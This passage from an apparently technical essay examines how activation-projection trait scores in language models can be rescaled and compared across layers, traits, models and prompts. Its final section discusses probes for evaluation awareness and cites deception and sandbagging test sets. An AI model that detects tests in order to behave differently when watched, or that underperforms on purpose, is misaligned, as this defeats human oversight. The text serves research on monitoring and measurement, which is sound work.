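About two-thirds of the improvement in each model came from scaling the activation. This helps because the filter combines values from many layers, and activation length changes with depth. The experiment is weaker evidence that score levels can be compared across models, because Mohammad and Bayazıt trained a separate classifier for each one. A cosine of 0.4 could indicate more harm in one model than in another without reducing accuracy.

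### Dividing by average activation length

A gentler correction divides every score at a given layer by the average length of activations there:

s / L, where L is the mean of ‖h‖ over a set of texts

All cases at that layer share the same divisor, so their order stays the same. What changes is the comparison between layers or models.

Activations usually grow with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured an average length of about 940 at the first layer, 19,400 two-thirds of the way through and 42,900 at the last. Projections grow with them. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a trait direction at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B while studying how a preference for owls passes from one model to the next. The mean projection rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27. Divided by average activation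 length, it was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. The preference therefore became more prominent in the first half of the model, and most of the later growth in the raw projection came from longer activations.

The last layer shows the same effect in reverse. Between layers 27 and 28, the mean projection fell by almost a third, from 156.2 to 108.4, while average activation length fell from 410.8 to 285.2. Dividing projection by length gives 0.38 at both layers, so the drop in projection isn't evidence that the preference weakened.

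Dividing by average activation length works if the loading grows in proportion to that length, but not if a layer lengthens activations by adding something unrelated to the trait. Suppose activations double in length from one layer to another only because the later layer adds information about grammar, at right angles to the trait direction. The intercept and loading stay the same, but dividing by length halves both. The same risk applies when comparing models, because the overall scale of a model's activations is largely arbitrary.

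A few unusual tokens can also dominate the average. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the first token's activation reaches 310 times the usual length at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b. They measured how similar activations are from layer to layer, averaging over all tokens. In Llama, their measure was 24% below a theoretical reference value with the first token included and 41% below without it. In Gemma, it was about 17% above the reference before correction and at least 27% below after every correction they tried. Scaling each token's activation to length one before averaging was enough to cause this change.

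If every token in a prompt has length 1 except the first, which has length 310, the average length is about 16 in a 20-token prompt and 2.5 in a 200-token prompt. Dividing each prompt's projection score by its own average length would then make the short prompt look more than six times weaker than the long one if their raw scores were identical. Leaving out the first token or using the median length avoids this.

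### Applying the model's final normalisation

Language models have a normalisation step of their own. Before a model turns its last activation into predictions about the next token, it rescales that activation, and some researchers apply the same step to activations or directions from earlier layers. In Gemma 2 it has the form

n(h)ᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n)

where gᵢ is a gain for each entry, which the model learned in training. Apart from a constant, the square root is the length of the activation, so without the gains this step would turn a projection into a multiple of the cosine similarity. The gains change the direction too. If the gains in the three-entry example were 1, 1 and 10, projecting a normalised activation onto (2, 1, 2) would amount to projecting the original onto (2, 1, 20), which points about 42 degrees away. No choice of c and k converts one score into the other.

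The effect appeared in Hollowell's work on emotions, which used Gemma to repeat a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of the 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector was its average activation in Gemma minus the average over all emotions. Much of the original result held up. The main axis of variation ran from pleasant to unpleasant emotions and accounted for 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

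Hollowell then took the dot product of each emotion vector with the output vectors for Gemma's 256,000 vocabulary items, to see which words each emotion vector promoted. For "nervous", the top items were forms of "anxiety" and "nervousness". When Hollowell applied the final normalisation to the emotion vectors before taking the dot products, the lists became much worse overall. "Guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", and fragments of words filled the list for "sad". The list for "angry" stayed clear, and the one for "calm" arguably improved.

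According to Hollowell, the gains, which reach about 82 in Gemma, suit complete activations. An emotion vector is a difference between two averages and lacks the large shared component that normally limits the gains' effect, so they amplify entries unrelated to the emotion. The problem is easy to miss because TransformerLens, a common tool for reading activations, merges the final normalisation into the output weights by default. Two researchers can therefore use the same formula on the same model and get different readings.

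### Subtracting a baseline

Lengths affect k. Subtracting a baseline changes c and aims at the intercept:

s − s₀ = λ(ξ − ξ₀) + ε − ε₀

Here s₀ is the score of a baseline, such as a neutral prompt or the original model before fine-tuning, and ξ₀ is the baseline's trait level. Subtracting s₀ cancels the intercept if it is the same in both cases. The difference still depends on the loading and on ξ₀, which becomes the zero point.

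In the earlier example (intercept 0 and loading 2 in chat, 3 and 1 in medical conversation), a chat reply with 2 units of sycophancy scored 4 and a medical reply with 1.5 units scored 4.5. Subtracting the score of a reply with no sycophancy in each context gives 4 and 1.5, which restores the right order but exaggerates the gap. If the baseline is instead the average reply, with 1.5 units of sycophancy in chat and none in medical conversation, subtracting its score gives 1 and 1.5, and the order is wrong again. Both subtractions remove the intercept, but the second gets the order wrong because its two baselines contain different amounts of sycophancy.

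Subtracting the baseline before or after projecting gives the same result with ordinary projections, but not with cosine similarity. Subtracting the frank mean (4, 1, 3) from the new answer leaves (2, 2, 0), whose cosine with the trait direction is 0.71. The sycophantic mean now has a cosine of 1, so the order is sensible again. But an activation only a tenth of the way from the frank mean to the sycophantic one would also have a cosine of 1, because it has moved in the same direction. This is why Vo and colleagues, who subtract the original model's activation on each prompt, keep the projection as a length. They expected the owl preference to shrink and to turn away from the trait direction, and a cosine would measure only the change in direction.

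### Standardising on a reference set

Standardising uses the average and the spread of scores on a reference set:

z = (s − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation, so a z of 1 means one standard deviation above the reference average. If the trait has mean κ and standard deviation τ in the reference set, then μ = α + λκ, and the expected value of z for a case with trait level ξ is

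√r × (ξ − κ)/τ

where r is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the trait and not from error. The intercept has gone, and the loading no longer appears directly. In their place are three properties of the reference set and the measure: the average trait level, its spread and the reliability.

The spread of the reference set and measurement error can each create a difference in z-scores where none exists. A reply two units above the reference average, measured without error, has a z of 2 if the trait's standard deviation in the reference set is 1, and 0.5 if it is 4. Customer service texts are probably all fairly polite, so a rude reply would look more extreme against them than against online arguments, even if both sets had the same average. Measurement error makes z-scores smaller. With a reliability of 0.25, every expected z is half what a perfect measure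 would give. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, a study of an antidepressant, describes both problems in standardised treatment effects, which depend on how varied the patients are and how reliable the questionnaire is.

Karny and colleagues' data show how much reliability can vary between traits. They had Claude Haiku write system prompts asking for each trait at one of five levels, then checked how well the requested level predicted the score. The level accounted for 73 to 90% of the variance for traits such as empathy and formality, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. If the requested level stands in for the trait, a prompt two standard deviations above average on the trait would have an expected z-score of 1.9 for the best-measured trait and 1.2 for hallucination.

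Standardising within each model causes a more basic problem, because it sets every model's average to zero, whatever the model's character. Suppose one model scores 2, 4 and 6 on three prompts and another scores 12, 14 and 16. Each set has a standard deviation of 2, so both become −1, 0 and 1. Moeller (2015), *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*, describes the same mistake in psychology, where researchers standardise scores within people, age groups or years and then compare the averages. A researcher who standardised each training checkpoint separately would see no change in the average, even if sycophancy rose throughout training.

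Using one shared mean and standard deviation for all models keeps the 10-point difference, but it also keeps every difference in intercept and loading, because c and k are the same for every model. No form of standardising can remove a model's intercept while keeping its average trait level, because the two affect the data only through their combined effect on μ. Standardising within each model is still useful for finding patterns within that model, such as which prompts produce unusually high scores.

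### Min–max scaling and percentile rank

Min–max scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

(s − min)/(max − min)

In psychology, the minimum and maximum are usually the lowest and highest possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 4 becomes (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5, regardless of who else took part. Moeller recommends this version over standardising because it keeps the original distances in proportion. Projections have no highest possible value, so researchers have to use the extremes they observe.

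*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tests this approach on small models that grade essays, and explains that rescaling over all the essays on one topic removes a model's overall harshness or leniency. In the measurement model, rescaling removes both the intercept and the loading if the lowest and highest cases have the same trait levels in every group. But if every essay in a batch is excellent, the worst one still gets the bottom grade. The study therefore also tests a version that estimates the scaling from 30 separate essays and then keeps it fixed.

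Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 also makes them depend on the lowest and highest scores, which are unstable. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but adding a fourth score of 22 turns the first three into 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The range also tends to grow with sample size. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3 standard deviations in a sample of 10 and 6.5 in a sample of 1,000, so typical scores will tend to end up closer together in a study with more prompts.

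Percentile rank avoids the problem with outliers by using only the order of the scores:

(rank − ½)/n

*Reading Between the Layers* (2026), which compares measures of quality across a model's layers, uses this formula for measures with extreme values and min–max scaling for well-behaved ones. The scores 2, 4, 6 and 22 become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and replacing 22 with 2,200 would not change these values. Ranks remove the intercept and any positive loading. They also remove any curve in the relationship between trait and score, as long as more of the trait always means a higher score. But they discard the distances between scores. Ranking within each model also gives every model an average of exactly 0.5, so it hides differences between models, just as standardising does. Comparing ranks from separate reference sets is fair only if the trait has the same distribution in each.

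### Interpolating between two pole scores

Instead of using whatever extremes turn up, a researcher can produce them on purpose. The model receives one instruction to avoid the trait and another to show it strongly, and the two resulting pole scores become the ends of the scale:

p = (s − s_low)/(s_high − s_low)

If errors average out and the measurement model's straight line holds, this equals

(ξ − ξ_low)/(ξ_high − ξ_low)

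This rescaling cancels both the intercept and the loading. It has an advantage over standardising within each model, because the average score of ordinary replies can still differ between models. However, it depends on the instructions producing the same two trait levels in every model. Suppose the low pole is 0 units of sycophancy in two models, but the high pole is 4 units in the first and 10 in the second. A reply with 2 units would then score 0.5 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

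Models respond differently to such instructions. A model that refuses to act "evil", as gpt-oss-20b did in work by Zeng and colleagues, could have a high pole close to its ordinary behaviour. Low poles can have the same problem. In Sun and Zhang's study, instructions to be selfish barely moved altruism scores. Dividing by the distance between the poles also magnifies errors when that distance is small. With poles at 5 and 5.5, an error of half a point moves the result by the full length of the scale.

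Karny and colleagues used a variant for their chart. For each trait, they generated 50 system prompts that called for the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score they obtained and negative scores by the size of the lowest:

s / max if s is positive, s / |min| if s is negative

Dividing positive scores by the maximum and negative scores by the absolute value of the minimum puts every trait between −1 and 1. However, this treats zero as the neutral point, although a projection of zero may not be neutral, so it does not remove the intercept. It also scales positive and negative scores by different amounts. If the extremes are −2 and 10, one point becomes 0.5 below zero and 0.1 above it.

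The extremes also depended on the wording of the prompts. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts gave larger scores even when the meaning was the same, so they varied the length from one to five sentences. They suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this is hard to reconcile with a score taken from the last token alone. Other designs use behaviour as a check. For example, *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines interpolation with a judge model's ratings.

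### How the choice of rescaling can reverse a ranking

Suppose a reply scores 12 on trait A and 3 on trait B. On a reference set, A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, while B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The low and high poles are 4 and 14 for A, and 0 and 10 for B.

| Method | Trait A | Trait B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 12 | 3 | A |
| Subtracting the reference mean | 12 − 10 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Equal |
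| Standardising | (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5 | (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 | B |
| Interpolating between poles | (12 − 4)/10 = 0.8 | (3 − 0)/10 = 0.3 | A |

A might be formality and B hostility. Ordinary replies vary a lot in formality, so a fairly formal reply is not unusual. They hardly vary in hostility, so a slightly hostile reply is unusual, even though it is much less hostile than what the model writes when told to be as hostile as possible. Standardising measures how unusual a reply is among the reference texts, while interpolation measures where it falls between two instructed extremes.

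Either order can reverse while the reply and its two raw scores stay the same. Adding some hostile role-play to the reference set might raise B's mean to 2 and its standard deviation to 4. B's standardised score would then be (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, below A's 0.5. A more forceful instruction might raise A's high pole from 14 to 44, which would reduce its interpolated score to 8/40 = 0.2, below B's 0.3. Within a single trait, all four methods rank replies in the same order, because each method applies the same c and k to every reply. Checking that a rescaled score ranks replies correctly on sycophancy therefore doesn't show whether it can be compared with a score for honesty.

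The reversal also happens with real data. Moeller (2025), in *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs*, describes research in which people rated two kinds of passion for an activity, harmonious and obsessive, on the same 1-to-7 scale. In the raw scores, every group was higher on harmonious passion. After standardising, one group appeared to be higher on obsessive passion, because its members were high on it only compared with other people. Moeller prefers the raw scores here, and the shared response scale gives them some meaning, since a 6 expresses stronger agreement than a 3 on either kind of passion. Projections onto two trait directions have no such response scale, so we have no more reason to treat A's lead of 12 to 3 as the true order than B's lead after standardising.

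## Can different traits be ranked against each other?

Readers who see a chart showing a chatbot as 80% empathetic and 30% sycophantic may rank empathy above sycophancy. That ranking could mean that the chatbot's empathy is further above its usual level than its sycophancy is, that its empathy is closer to the maximum, or that it has more empathy than sycophancy. These three comparisons can produce different rankings even for one reply from one model, and each requires a different way of linking the two traits' scores.

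### What a ranking can mean

A researcher needs a reference set of texts to claim that one trait is further above its norm than another. She scores these texts on both directions and uses the results to convert each trait's scores to standard deviations from its mean. This treats one standard deviation of formality as equal to one of hostility. On this measure, the earlier reply that scored 12 on formality and 3 on hostility stood out more for its hostility. The claim is complete only when it names the reference texts, as in "compared with 1,000 customer service replies".

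To claim that one trait is closer to its maximum than another, a researcher needs two pole scores for each trait and a rule that treats equal fractions of the distance between them as equal. The maximum has to be set from what the model writes or from a fixed set of instructions, because stronger steering always raises the projection at the steered layer but does not always make the trait more visible. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that a trait becomes more visible in the text as steering gets stronger, and then less visible. If sycophancy peaks at a strength of four and the text becomes incoherent at eight, the incoherent text has the higher projection.

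Karny and colleagues make this kind of claim in their chart, because they divide each score by the most extreme one they obtained from prompts. They also used the scores to test how well people predict a chatbot's traits. Eighty participants wrote system prompts for an emotional support companion and rated from 0 to 10 where it would fall between the two ends of each trait. The researchers converted these ratings to the chart's scale and concluded that participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. This conclusion assumes that a participant's 10 means the same as the highest projection from the researchers' prompts. A participant who gives a 10 to any very warm chatbot could predict its behaviour perfectly and still appear to be wrong if its projection is below that maximum.

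A latent trait has no natural unit, so the claim that a reply has more of one trait than of another has no meaning until someone supplies a unit from outside. Suppose a reply has 2 units of formality and 1.5 units of hostility. If we measure hostility in units half the size, the reply has 3 units of it, and the loading halves, so every score stays the same. The reply is now more hostile than formal, even though it hasn't changed. Comparing two replies on hostility avoids this problem because both values double.

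Projections onto different trait directions share a unit because each direction has length one, but it is a unit of distance in activation space. It would allow a ranking of traits only if the same change in each trait moved the activation equally far, and steering experiments give little reason to expect that. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two models along directions for the Big Five personality traits. In Ministral-8B, the difference between positive and negative steering was 3.3 points for openness and 0.7 for neuroticism on a judge model's 1-to-5 scale. This isn't a clean test, because the steered layer varied with the trait.

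An outside unit would measure something that both traits affect. Doctors can compare smoking with inactivity by the years of life lost to each, even though cigarettes and hours of sitting can't be compared directly. Researchers could likewise compare sycophancy and hostility by how many users stop using a chatbot because of each. That would rank the traits by their effect on users, and ranking them by a different outcome, such as factual errors, could give a different order.

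### Does a shared population make traits comparable?

Psychometricians can link two tests that have no questions in common by giving both to the same people, a method called common-person equating. If a group of pupils averages 40 on one reading test and 50 on another, with the same spread, a 40 on the first corresponds to a 50 on the second. *Common-person equating with the Rasch model* applied the method to 14 forms of a reading comprehension test and got practically the same results as a procedure based on question difficulty.

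Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, extend the idea to different traits. They wanted assistants that neither flatter users nor dodge their questions, and they measured anti-sycophancy, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Their scores come from behaviour and not from activations. Two judge models mark each reply against yes-or-no criteria, and a statistical model separates the quality of the reply from other influences:

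log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − γ − δ − φ

P is the probability of a "yes", θ is the quality of the reply, γ is the strictness of the judge, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and φ is the difficulty of the question. The unit is the logit, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues fit this model separately for each trait. They then average anti-sycophancy and trustworthiness into a "Dignity" score, and empathy and creativity into a "Peer" score.

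Averaging in this way requires the traits' scores to have the same zero and the same unit. Wang and colleagues argue that they do, because the same models answered the same questions and the same judges scored the answers.

The argument does not hold for the scale's zero point. Within each trait, the fitting procedure sets the average strictness, criterion difficulty and question difficulty to zero, but empathy and creativity have different criteria. Suppose a model passes 88% of the empathy criteria and 50% of the creativity criteria, which gives θ values of about 2 and 0. The model may be better at empathy, or the empathy criteria may be easier, but setting both average difficulties to zero attributes the whole gap to the model.

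Judges can also be stricter about one trait than another. When Wang and colleagues tried Gemini as a third judge, its strictness reached 2.47 logits on anti-sycophancy. The ranking of replies within each trait hardly changed, which supports comparisons within a trait. But a shift that affects all the scores on a trait equally would not change their ranking.

The unit may not be comparable across traits either. One logit multiplies the odds by the same factor for every trait, but that doesn't make it the same amount of each trait. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Equating/Linking with Anchors* (2004) warns that the "substantive length of the logit" often differs between datasets. Winsteps' *Comparing tests or instruments* describes the usual check, which is to plot people's results on one test against their results on the other and see whether the line has a slope of one.

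Wang and colleagues scored 18 model versions: Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, each before training and after each of eight training methods. Anti-sycophancy scores ran from −7.2 to 15.2, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Creativity scores ran from −1.8 to 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Scoring both traits on the same models cannot show whether training changed sycophancy about three times as much as creativity or whether a logit of anti-sycophancy is a smaller step than a logit of creativity.

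Very high scores make the unit still harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 passed 78% of the criteria for Dignity on average, which corresponds to about 1.2 logits, but its calibrated score was 10.5. A score that high would mean passing a typical criterion more than 99.99% of the time. A likely reason is that the method estimates θ separately for every reply from a handful of yes-or-no marks. When all the marks are "yes", the best-fitting value is infinite, and only the fitting procedure's penalty on large values keeps the estimate finite. How high the scores go then depends partly on the strength of that penalty.

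These uncertainties can change a ranking. One version of Qwen3-4B scored 15.2 on anti-sycophancy and −3.4 on trustworthiness, and another scored 4.8 and 6.7. Averaging the two traits gives Dignity scores of 5.9 and 5.7, which puts the first version slightly ahead. If a logit of anti-sycophancy represented half as much as a logit of trustworthiness, the anti-sycophancy scores would need to be halved before averaging. The averages would then be 2.1 and 4.5, which would put the second version well ahead.

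The more basic problem is that common-person equating is for tests of the same thing. Yu and Osborn Popp (2005), in *Test Equating by Common Items and Common Subjects*, include the construct (the quality being measured) and the population among the things two tests must share. Two reading tests should rank pupils in nearly the same order. But across Wang and colleagues' 18 versions, anti-sycophancy and trustworthiness correlate at only 0.24, and empathy and creativity at −0.20. Wang and colleagues found that the traits in each pair were more closely related in GPT-4o under six different prompts, but that pattern evidently does not hold after training.

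Yu and Osborn Popp use the term "moderation" for linking tests that measure different constructs. As with the earlier comparison of height and weight, such linking can only show where someone stands in a group on each measure. Similarly, scoring the same thousand replies on a sycophancy direction and an honesty direction can only show where each reply stands relative to the group's norm for each trait.

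### How the quality of a direction distorts a ranking

Even a comparison with each trait's norm assumes that the directions measure their traits equally well. Suppose each trait has a true direction, v, and that the fitted direction, d, has a cosine of p with it. Then d consists of a part along v and a part along some other direction, u, at right angles to v:

d = p v + √(1 − p²) u

The projection score of an activation h is therefore

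s = p (h · v) + √(1 − p²) (h · u)

The first term is the score that a perfect direction would give, multiplied by p. The second is leakage from whatever else lies along u, such as the reply's length or subject. When p is below about 0.71, leakage has more weight than the trait.

In the following example, the reply has a true score of 10 on sycophancy and 8 on formality, but the sycophancy direction is much less accurate.

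| Trait | p | True score | Score if h · u = 0 | Score if h · u = 5 | Score if h · u = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Formality | 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 6.0 |

Sycophancy should rank first, but it does so only when unrelated content happens to raise its score. Standardising does not correct this. If the trait and the leakage vary independently and by the same amount in the reference set, the expected z-score is p times the true one. A reply two standard deviations above the norm on both traits would then have an expected z-score of 1.2 for sycophancy and 1.9 for formality. Interpolating between poles removes the factor p only if the reply and both poles have the same leakage.

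Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so p has to be estimated indirectly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a simple statistic that may help, the signal-to-noise ratio of the example texts:

SNR = ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

In the three-entry example from earlier, the difference between the means was (2, 1, 2), with a squared length of 9. The variances of 4, 1 and 1 add up to 6 in each group and 12 across both, so the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75.

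Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety) in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They fitted a direction to half of each dataset and steered the model on the other half. They measured steerability as how fast the model's preference for the target answer grew with steering strength. Steerability correlated with the ratio at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers.

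Part of this correlation is built in. Bhattarai and Alhanai steered with multiples of the unscaled mean difference, so a longer difference steers the model more strongly at the same multiple, and its squared length is also the ratio's numerator. They checked for this on the persona datasets, where the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than the numerator or denominator alone, except on Qwen3-4B.

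To find out why the ratio works, they generated artificial activations from known directions so that they could measure p. Over 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the ratio and p was 0.91. The ratio correlated much more weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and hardly at all with the overlap between the features' directions. A low ratio therefore means the fitted direction may be far from the true one.

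A high signal-to-noise ratio is less reassuring, because the artificial data left out a common source of error. In that data, the other features had the same distribution in both groups of examples, so the groups differed on them only by chance. In real examples, sycophantic replies may also be consistently longer than frank ones. Suppose the groups differ by 3 along the true sycophancy direction and by 4 along a direction for length, at right angles to it. The total difference is then 5, and p falls from 1 to 0.6. If the variances stay the same, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 9/12 to 25/12, even though the estimated direction is now less accurate.

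Fitting the direction more than once gives another estimate of p. If two fitted directions have the same p and unrelated errors, their cosine is p². The three "evil" directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted had cosines below 0.5, so if all three were attempts at one true direction, p would be below 0.71. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* likewise found that seven types of prompt gave different directions for the same behaviour, although they steered about equally well. The estimate of p is too high if the attempts share an error, as they would if the sycophantic examples were too long in every set, and too low if the trait has several real components and each attempt finds a different one.

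Example texts display some traits much more cleanly than others, so a ranking of traits by projection score partly reflects how good the examples were.

### Overlap between trait directions

Leakage can also come from another trait on the list. If the directions for sycophancy and agreeableness have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation 10 units along the sycophancy direction raises its agreeableness score by 5. Both traits will seem to have increased, even if the model has only become more sycophantic.

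How much directions overlap depends on the choice of traits. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three sets of traits in three families of models using effective rank, which is 100% if all the directions are at right angles and 20% for a set of five identical directions. The Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, both designed for psychological measurement, scored 97 to 99%. A set of traits assembled without such a framework scored 85%. A set with a high score can still contain two traits that share a direction. Under the usual definition of effective rank, ten directions would score just under 90% if two were identical and the rest were at right angles.

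Other studies of the Big Five disagree about how much trait directions overlap. Feng and colleagues describe their directions as orthogonal (at right angles), and Frising and Balcells also found little overlap. Bhandari and colleagues report substantial overlap in both of their models. This may be partly because they built on a method from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) that looks for trait directions within a small shared subspace, and directions are more likely to overlap in a few dimensions than in thousands.

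Adjusting the directions until they are all at right angles removes their geometric overlap but does little to separate the traits in the model's behaviour. Bhandari and colleagues compared positive and negative steering before and after this adjustment, again on the 1-to-5 scale. Before the adjustment, steering openness in Llama-3-8B changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. Afterwards, the changes were 2.9 and −3.0. *Persona Trait Independence* also found that removing the overlap made a negligible difference to behaviour.

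The cosine between two directions doesn't measure whether the traits occur together. Polite replies may usually also be formal, in which case their politeness and formality scores would correlate even if the two directions were at right angles. Removing overlap between traits also doesn't give their scores a common unit, just as height and weight would be no easier to rank against each other if they were uncorrelated.

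### Ceilings and unequal headroom

Traits also differ in how much they can increase. The broadest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge rated each trait from 0 to 100, both without steering and at increasing steering strengths. They called a trait natural if it started at 70 or above and gained no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called it intractable if it started below 70 and gained little, or if they could not obtain usable examples. The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order, with the average gain in points.

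| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because the model would not write the examples. A ranking of that model's traits would also leave it out, and readers could mistake its absence for a low score.

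The categories are fairly stable. Moving the starting cut-off to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the required gain to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels per model. The ratings are less reliable for gpt-oss-20b because it also served as the judge and graded its own replies.

All nine traits for agents, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. The largest gains were mostly for exaggerated or unwanted styles. In Qwen3-8B, hyperbole gained 42 points, impoliteness 41 and hallucination 39. But scores cannot exceed 100, so a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points, and a small gain does not necessarily mean that its direction is weak. For example, a trait that rises from 20 to 60 gains five times as many points as one that rises from 90 to 98, but it gains only 50% of the points available to it, compared with 80% for the other.

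A ceiling does not explain every small gain. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour rating by 27 points, and steering towards empathy lowered the empathy rating by 8. Adding more of a direction can evidently reduce the behaviour it is meant to strengthen.

Zeng and colleagues plot the traits on a map, with starting level on one axis and gain on the other, both min–max scaled from 0 to 1. One trait with an extreme value, such as humour, can therefore shift the positions of the others. If the gain axis for gpt-oss-20b runs from its lowest value, −27.4, to its highest, 45.5, a trait that steering did not change sits at 27.4/72.9, or 0.38. In Qwen3-8B, where gains ranged from −1.6 to 42.3, it would sit at 0.04. The scaling preserves the order of the traits along each axis, but a position of 0.38 does not represent 38% of any fixed amount.

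How strongly a model can express a trait also depends on which other traits are present. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of the general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell sharply in 40. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits, such as "evil" and "sarcastic". A trait may therefore be unable to reach the maximum measured for it alone when another trait is strong.

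The two meaningful ways to rank traits, by closeness to the maximum and by distance from the norm, tend to conflict because some traits have more room to rise than others. A trait that the model shows by default is already near its maximum and cannot rise far above its norm, while a trait that it normally avoids can rise far above its norm and still be well short of its maximum. Suppose empathy averages 92 out of 100 and rises to 95 in one reply, while hallucination averages 5 and rises to 30. Empathy is much closer to its maximum, but hallucination has moved further from its norm unless its ratings normally vary more than eight times as much as empathy's. An auditor who ranks traits by closeness to the maximum will mostly list the qualities that training instilled, while one who ranks them by distance from the norm is more likely to notice the hallucination.

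## Does a score mean the same thing under different prompts?

A monitor might apply one sycophancy direction to one model in thousands of conversations. Differences between traits or models then cannot distort the comparison, but differences between prompts can. An activation in the middle of a reply also reflects the system prompt, the topic, the format, the language and the earlier turns, so each prompt p can have an intercept and a loading of its own:

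s = αₚ + λₚξ + ε

Comparing levels across prompts therefore assumes scalar invariance.

### Prompts that add a constant

A prompt's format can cause uniform differential item functioning (DIF), which means it shifts scores by the same amount at every level of the trait. Suppose three chat replies contain 1, 2 and 3 units of sycophancy and score 2, 4 and 6. If a multiple-choice format adds 5 points, equally sycophantic multiple-choice replies score 7, 9 and 11. The least sycophantic multiple-choice reply then outscores the most sycophantic chat reply.

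In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found this kind of format effect when studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually fit a direction for it by contrasting benchmark questions with real users' messages. Benchmark questions mostly follow rigid templates, so the direction may track the template rather than the test. Devbunova fitted a classifier to this contrast in Llama-3.1-8B, with the two sets matched for length, and had another model rewrite users' messages as benchmark questions. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting messages in an academic tone, without a template, had almost no effect.

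The classifier also missed all the items in one conversational test set. This is weaker evidence, because the items were only the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test, and a person might not recognise them as tests either.

Leakage can cause both errors, just as length distorted a sycophancy direction in the earlier example. If benchmark questions differ from users' messages by 3 along a true "test" direction and by 4 along a format direction, the fitted direction is (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary messages average 0 on this direction and benchmark questions average 5, so a halfway cut-off is 2.5. The classifier then flags a user's message in benchmark format, which scores 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and misses a test in conversational form, which scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

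Constants matter most when researchers apply a cut-off chosen on one dataset to another. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted an evaluation-awareness direction in Llama-3.3-70B and averaged the projection over all the tokens of a prompt. They chose the cut-off that best separated tests from real use in the stages_oversight dataset, then applied it to tests of deception. It flagged 100% of prompts about insider trading, 94% about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% about role-playing and 37% in the AI Liar set. They concluded that many deception tests may look artificial to models.

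This conclusion assumes that all the datasets have the same intercept and loading. In the sycophancy example, a cut-off of 5 flags one chat reply in three but every multiple-choice reply. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more structured formatting, and that real users' maths questions sometimes crossed the cut-off.

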